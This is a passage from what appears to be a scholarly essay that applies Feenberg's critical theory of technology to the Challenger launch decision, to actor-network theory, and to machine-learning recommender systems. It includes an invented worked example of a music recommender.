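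Kochan tests the point on the Challenger launch. Feenberg had suggested that managers demanded numbers and discounted Boisjoly's observations mainly to keep to the schedule. Kochan replies that both the contractor's engineers and NASA's had found a flaw in the data against launching, and that Boisjoly could not quantify his worries. Nobody in the discussion, including Boisjoly, thought private observations should count in the same way as standard engineering data, and demanding numbers was normal practice. Kochan concludes that any bias was what Feenberg calls a formal bias, here towards evidence that everyone could inspect.

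This reading seems to fit Feenberg's theory better than his own does. It places the bias in the ordinary standards of a technical discipline, where the theory would lead us to look for it, and it does not assume that anyone acted in bad faith. But it does not show that the standards were good, and a community that can accept an experienced engineer's warning only when it is expressed in figures may have reason to change those standards.

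By 2020 Feenberg had moved closer to Kochan, at least in emphasis. He calls technical disciplines rational in the everyday sense that they rest on evidence and logical argument, which he says has nothing to do with "pure reason". He also says they carry values from earlier times wherever technical considerations leave the discipline undetermined. He does not extend this claim to the truth of natural science. In *Transforming Technology*, he had justified treating technology and science differently on the grounds that ordinary people take part in technical systems and can change them from within, whereas science affects people only through technology. Kochan would not accept this limit, because he regards scientific knowledge as a product of social negotiation too. The theory of two levels does not need to settle this disagreement, since it is a theory of technology.

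### Whether things have agency

Actor-network theorists count things as well as people among the actors in a network. A speed bump, for example, does part of a police officer's job. Feenberg sees a close resemblance between their work and his. They describe how people simplify things to enlist them in a network, which is like primary instrumentalization. They also describe how people delegate norms to devices that then guide users' behaviour, which is like secondary instrumentalization. But critics object that Feenberg's primary moments, which set a detached human subject over a manipulated object, leave no room for the active contribution of things.

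Feenberg answers that the theory recognizes the agency of things without using the term, and he lists three forms of it:

- Technology shapes the identity and abilities of the people who use it. Carpenters are carpenters because of their tools and practices.
- The available technology shapes the world people live in, and what it is to be a person in that world.
- Technology has unintended consequences, such as pollution, that may return to harm those who caused them. To see the connection, we may have to look at a larger area or a longer period.

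The first form is close to vocation. The third limits autonomization, because the actor may be protected from the effects of the action only temporarily. Feenberg had made a related point in 2002, when he wrote that human beings are not gods and belong to every system they act on. Managers, for instance, cannot influence workers without approaching them and becoming somewhat vulnerable to them.

Feenberg still maintains that technical action is unequal, since the person who acts usually changes the world far more than the world changes that person. He also argues that much of the passivity critics find in his theory is a feature of the systems he studies. Modern managers and designers often try to suppress the agency of people and things, and a theory that attributed agency equally to everything would make this hard to see.

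This last argument is strong where the objects are people. A worker on an assembly line could plan the job, but the design of the line prevents it, so we can compare what the worker does with what they might have done. The comparison is less clear for a river behind a dam, because a river makes no plans.

The list of three also omits how materials affect a design while people are still working on it, which is the contribution that matters most to many students of technology. All three forms describe what technology does to people afterwards. Feenberg's concept of positioning accounts for this contribution better, since actors who rely on an object's own tendencies must also adjust to them. Engineers who use a refrigerant, for example, have to work with the temperature at which it evaporates. The object here helps to determine the result, whether or not we call that agency.

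## How the theory has been applied to machine learning

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of having engineers write every rule. Several authors have applied Feenberg's work to it, but they usually use one or two of his concepts, and few apply all eight moments. Mühlhoff (2025), for example, cites him for the general point that society and technology shape each other. Feenberg's own remarks about internet companies that harvest personal data concern who controls the platforms, not how the algorithms learn.

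### Recommender systems and behaviourism

A recommender system chooses what to show each person on a service such as Netflix, Amazon or Spotify. De Jong and Prey (2022), in *The Behavioral Code*, argue that these systems have a formal bias, the kind that needs no prejudiced designer, and that it comes from a technical code they identify as behaviourism. Behaviourism is the school of psychology, associated with John B. Watson and B. F. Skinner, that studies what people do without appealing to what goes on in their minds. The argument runs roughly as follows:

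1. Recommenders use many techniques, but all of them assume that a person's past actions predict that person's preferences.
2. To rely on this assumption is to treat people as behaviourists do.
3. Designers have built the assumption into the ordinary practice of their field, where it looks like a purely technical matter.
4. Recommenders therefore promote a narrow view of human beings and make alternatives harder to see, even when they work as intended.

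Cressman summarizes the complaint in *The Necessity of Critique*, the volume that contains the chapter, by saying that such systems record what people do but not why. They are also conservative, because they infer what people might want from past behavior.

Recommender researchers have themselves used the label "behaviourist". Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, called behaviourism the "currently-dominant paradigm" for building and evaluating recommenders, and urged developers to listen to what users say as well as observe what they do.

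Even so, the second premise is the weakest. A doctor can take a patient's temperature without believing that illness is nothing but temperature. Similarly, a developer may use play counts because they are plentiful and easy to collect, without holding any theory of the mind. Developers also describe their work in terms that a strict behaviourist would avoid. Khosrowi and Beck's *Like It or Not* (2026) reports that the dominant account in the literature is that recommenders estimate users' preferences to find good items for them. Culture Digitally's *Are Surveillance Capitalists Behaviorists?* (2020) raises a historical objection to a similar charge against companies that profit from personal data. Computing developed alongside a revolt against behaviourism, led by psychologists who thought of the mind as something like a computer program that makes plans and carries them out.

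De Jong and Prey partly answer this by noting that a behaviourist can still use words such as "preference" if the words refer to tendencies to behave in certain ways. But they also describe behaviourism as a framework that no experiment could refute. If every system that predicts from behaviour counts as behaviourist, whatever its designers think, the premise is true by definition and the comparison with Skinner adds little.

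The argument depends only on the claim that designers treat a record of behaviour as sufficient evidence of what people want, not on the label. *Beyond Our Behavior* (2020) distinguishes data that people produce without thinking from data that come from conscious, reflective action. For example, a listener who lets the next song play is not necessarily expressing a wish to hear it.

This version of the argument also clarifies what would count as a better recommender. De Jong and Prey mention Gobo, a news aggregator from the MIT Media Lab that let users adjust qualities such as the political range or seriousness of what they saw with sliders. They also cite a proposal to let people choose between several recommender "personae" to suit their current interests. Such designs support Feenberg's view that technical considerations don't settle how a recommender must work, but they don't show whether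 companies have any reason to adopt them.

### Systems that do not visibly break down

In another chapter of the same volume, Yoni Van Den Eede asks how users could contest such systems at all. Feenberg's examples of successful protest usually begin with a failure that people can notice, as when residents of Flint saw and smelled the problem with their water. Van Den Eede is concerned with "algorithmic things", loose networks of data, algorithms and devices that nobody can point to as a single object. As Cressman summarizes the chapter, these systems can extend surveillance or erode privacy while appearing to work normally, so there is no breakdown to start a protest. Van Den Eede proposes supplementing Feenberg's theory with object-oriented ontology, the philosophical view that there is always more to things than how people use and understand them.

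The problem is serious for the secondary level because initiative often depends on users noticing what a system does to them. A listener can notice a bad song, but not the songs that the service never offered. It is less clear that a new ontology would help. Someone who compared the songs the service offers across thousands of listeners could find patterns that none of them could see alone, but this would require access to the company's records more than a new ontology.

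### Concretization and the age of the theory

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Lo, 2024), a doctoral dissertation with Feenberg on its committee, relies on Simondon's idea of concretization, in which one structure serves several functions. Lo stresses that concretization can also join a machine to its surroundings. Simondon's example is the Guimbal turbine, whose generator sits in an oil-filled casing inside a power station's water pipe. The water drives the turbine and also carries away the generator's heat, so the machine depends on the surroundings it uses.

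Lo compares two philosophers who extended this idea from nature to society. Feenberg sees it as a way to meet social demands without losing efficiency. The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler feared that people themselves were becoming a working part of the system, because their smartphones constantly extract the data it needs. Lo considers the two views compatible. Both require some way for social criticism to influence technical invention, but they differ over whether social movements are strengthening that influence or automated systems are blocking it.

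Stiegler's worry creates a difficulty for Feenberg, who treats concretization as a mark of good design. On a music service, listening both entertains the listener and supplies data for training the recommender. The design is concretized because one activity serves two functions, but the second function meets a demand of the company, not the listener. Concretization can show that a design combines several demands efficiently, but not whose demands the design ought to meet.

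In *Behind the Silicon Curtain*, a dissertation on big data, Kehlenbach (2022) sets out to build on Feenberg and other critical theorists but finds their work insufficient for understanding data today. Kehlenbach places Feenberg in a "second wave" of critics, mostly from the 1990s, whose idea of technology is out of date. Feenberg considers a car a technology, while people today are more likely to say that a car *contains* technology, such as GPS. Kehlenbach therefore wants a new critical theory for digital technology and the data it collects.

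The change in usage does not affect the two levels, which Feenberg has applied to things as different as arrows and data networks. Kehlenbach's own history of data lends itself to analysis at both levels. Drawing on Jacqueline Wernimont's study of plague registers, he describes how narrative accounts of individual deaths gave way to numbers in a table. The compilers took each death out of its story and kept few of its details. They also left out deaths they thought unimportant, including those of women and transients, which was a social judgement about what to count.

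### A music recommender at both levels

The music service in this illustration is invented, and the analysis is not Feenberg's own. The service has three listeners and four songs, and it recorded how often each listener played each song last month.

| Listener | Lullaby | Ballad | Dance track | March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 10 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

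To find a new song for Ana, the service looks for the listener most like her. It multiplies two listeners' play counts for each song, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of the two rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. The result is 0 when two listeners share no songs and 1 when they play the same songs in the same proportions. It is 140 / √(160 × 190), or about 0.80, for Ana and Ben, and 0 for Ana and Chloe. Ben often plays the dance track and Ana never has, so the service recommends it to her.

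Ana's count of 12 could mean that she loves the lullaby, that she is sick of it but plays it to get her child to sleep, or that her phone repeated it after she dozed off. The service has taken the 12 plays out of the evenings on which they happened, which is decontextualization, and kept only the fact that they happened, which is reductionism. A single database entry does both, which supports the view that the two are aspects of one act.

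The first stage, which produces the count, already involves more than technical choices. Somebody had to decide that plays were worth logging and how much of a song has to run before it counts as played. Suppose the service ignored songs started by autoplay, and ten of Ana's twelve plays of the lullaby had started that way. If all the other plays in the table still counted, her similarity to Ben would fall from 0.80 to 0.65. In her chapter on big data, which Cressman also summarizes, Sally Wyatt argues more generally that data are never simply given, because people build concepts into the classifications and algorithms they use to interpret them.

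The choice of what to optimize is social too. The service could try to maximize plays, the number of subscribers who stay, or the number of songs that listeners are still glad to have heard a month later. Each goal would lead to a different recommender. In *Captivating Algorithms*, Seaver (2019) reports on fieldwork with developers of music recommenders across the United States between 2011 and 2016. When he asked how they judged whether their systems worked, they most often said that a good recommender kept users on the platform and helped the company capture market share.

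Facebook has changed such a goal in practice. Its formula for ranking posts includes a measure of the quality of news sources. Kehlenbach describes how Facebook gave this measure more weight before the 2020 US presidential election and less afterwards, because people had been spending less time on the site. The weight is a very literal technical code, since Facebook turned a judgement about how much accurate news matters into a number in a formula.

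Some of the other moments fit the music service better than others. Systematization connects the play counts to a catalogue, to licences from record companies, and to listeners' phones. Mediation is superficial if it consists only of cover art and friendly playlist titles. It goes deeper if the service guarantees little-known musicians a share of recommendations, because the value behind that guarantee changes the ranking itself.

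Positioning fits music recommendation especially well. Developers arrange songs so that listeners' own habits keep them on the service, rather than forcing them to listen. Seaver found that developers often spoke of users as prey and recommenders as traps. The metaphor is apt because a trap also depends on the animal's habits. This language may also be evidence of vocation, if years of this work teach developers to see a love of music as a retention problem. But they might have picked up the language from the business world before they started this work.

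Initiative includes how Ana responds to the dance track. She might open a separate profile for her child's songs, or ignore the recommendations and exchange playlists with friends. The first option depends on a feature that designers chose to provide, but she needs no one's permission for the second.

A larger system would fit the primary level less neatly. In Feenberg's examples, a person sees that an edge cuts or that a trunk rolls, and keeps that quality. But engineers who train a large neural network do not choose which patterns in the data it will use. Shakeri (2026) points out in *The Metaphysics We Train* that these patterns emerge during training, and that often nobody can say exactly what they are. People still choose the data and the goal, but a procedure carries out part of the reduction. Feenberg's account of the technical subject does not provide for this, or for the possibility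 that the people in control do not know the results.

### Whether retraining contradicts autonomization

Autonomization shields an actor from the effects of acting on an object. A recommender that learns from its own users seems to do the opposite, since its effects on them come back to it as data. Suppose Ana lets the dance track run three times when autoplay starts it. If the service counts these plays, her row becomes 12, 4, 3, 0, and her similarity to Ben rises from 0.80 to 0.92. She now looks more like Ben because the service treated her as if she were like him. When engineers retrain the system, it will learn from these plays as if she had chosen them.

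Hildebrandt (2022), in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, links such loops to commercial incentives. Those who pay for recommendations want sales or advertising revenue, so we should expect the algorithm to favour lucrative preferences and help produce the preferences it is meant to detect. Shakeri likewise observes that a deployed recommender both predicts and shapes behaviour.

This does not contradict autonomization if the actor is the company, because only the kinds of data it has chosen to log come back to it. It has no record of Ana's annoyance at hearing dance music in a dark nursery unless she skips the song or cancels her subscription. The company is like a hunter whose rifle corrects its own aim after every shot, but who still feels only the recoil. It is not completely shielded, however. It may mistake its own influence for its listeners' taste and make worse predictions,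 and it will lose money if enough listeners leave. But these reactions are delayed and dispersed, which is how Feenberg describes the effects of technical action in general.

Retraining is a bigger problem for positioning. A clockmaker uses gravity without changing it, but a recommender that alters its listeners' tastes partly creates the tendencies it exploits. Advertising did this long before machine learning, but retraining makes the process continuous and automatic. The definition of positioning therefore needs to allow for the possibility that people's tendencies change as others exploit them.

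### What a second level adds to a Heideggerian reading

Shakeri, a data scientist, interprets machine learning through Heidegger and does not draw on Feenberg. Shakeri does not claim that neural networks literally have a human way of being, but mainly argues that machine learning belongs to what Heidegger calls enframing and that technical improvements do not change this. In Shakeri's view, these improvements help people calculate better but do not lead them to ask whether to calculate at all.

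Many models learn by minimizing squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and outcomes. Suppose that half of all listeners play the lullaby 24 times a month and the other half never play it. If the model knows nothing else about a new listener, the expected error of a prediction *p* is ½(24 − *p*)² + ½*p*². This is smallest when *p* is 12, although nobody plays the song 12 times. Shakeri compares this averaging to what Heidegger called levelling, the reduction of different possibilities to a standard average. Shakeri acknowledges that engineers have methods that would predict two separate groups, but those methods still turn the listeners into a probability distribution.

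Shakeri makes a similar point about fairness. Engineers can train a model to minimize errors while keeping the disparity between two groups below some limit. This may do real good, but it also turns justice into one more quantity to trade against accuracy.

Feenberg's second level adds the question of who selected squared error, decided which groups to compare, and set the limit on the disparity between them. Different organizations make these choices differently, with different results for the people affected. Enframing cannot explain those differences because it applies equally to every choice. Feenberg had earlier made a similar objection, that Heidegger's account could not distinguish electricity from atom bombs.

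The second level also suggests a better explanation of some failures than the one Shakeri gives. Shakeri argues that a recommender promotes divisive content to attract clicks because it lacks what Heidegger called Care. Nothing is at stake for the machine, so it cannot consider whether it should be optimizing at all. But the people who changed Facebook's ranking formula, and then changed it back, had plenty at stake. They were free to do so without answering to users, which seems to explain the outcome better than anything the machine lacks. Shakeri concedes that corporations and bureaucracies often optimize in the same way, which further weakens the explanation from Care.

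The two approaches also give different reasons why reform is slow. Shakeri notes that some researchers have turned to participatory design and to people's right to contest automated decisions, but says this work remains marginal because institutions crave the apparent objectivity of numbers. Another reason, suggested by operational autonomy, is that both reforms would take decisions away from managers who now make them alone. Shakeri's main practical proposal is to teach data scientists to recognize the worldview built into their tools and to notice when calculation is inappropriate. Feenberg would presumably reply, as he did to Heidegger, that a new attitude can leave every machine unchanged, but this would be a little unfair to Shakeri, who also wants data scientists to recognize when they should not deploy a model at all.

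Secondary instrumentalization helps little in deciding whether to refuse a system altogether. It describes how people fit a device to a way of life, so it helps a critic compare one recommender with another. But some people object to any system that scores human beings, for example by predicting whether a prisoner will commit another crime. Better data and wider consultation about the formula would not satisfy them, because they reject the scoring itself. Feenberg's commitment to democracy allows the public to refuse such a system, but his theory of two levels gives no criterion for deciding when the public should do so.
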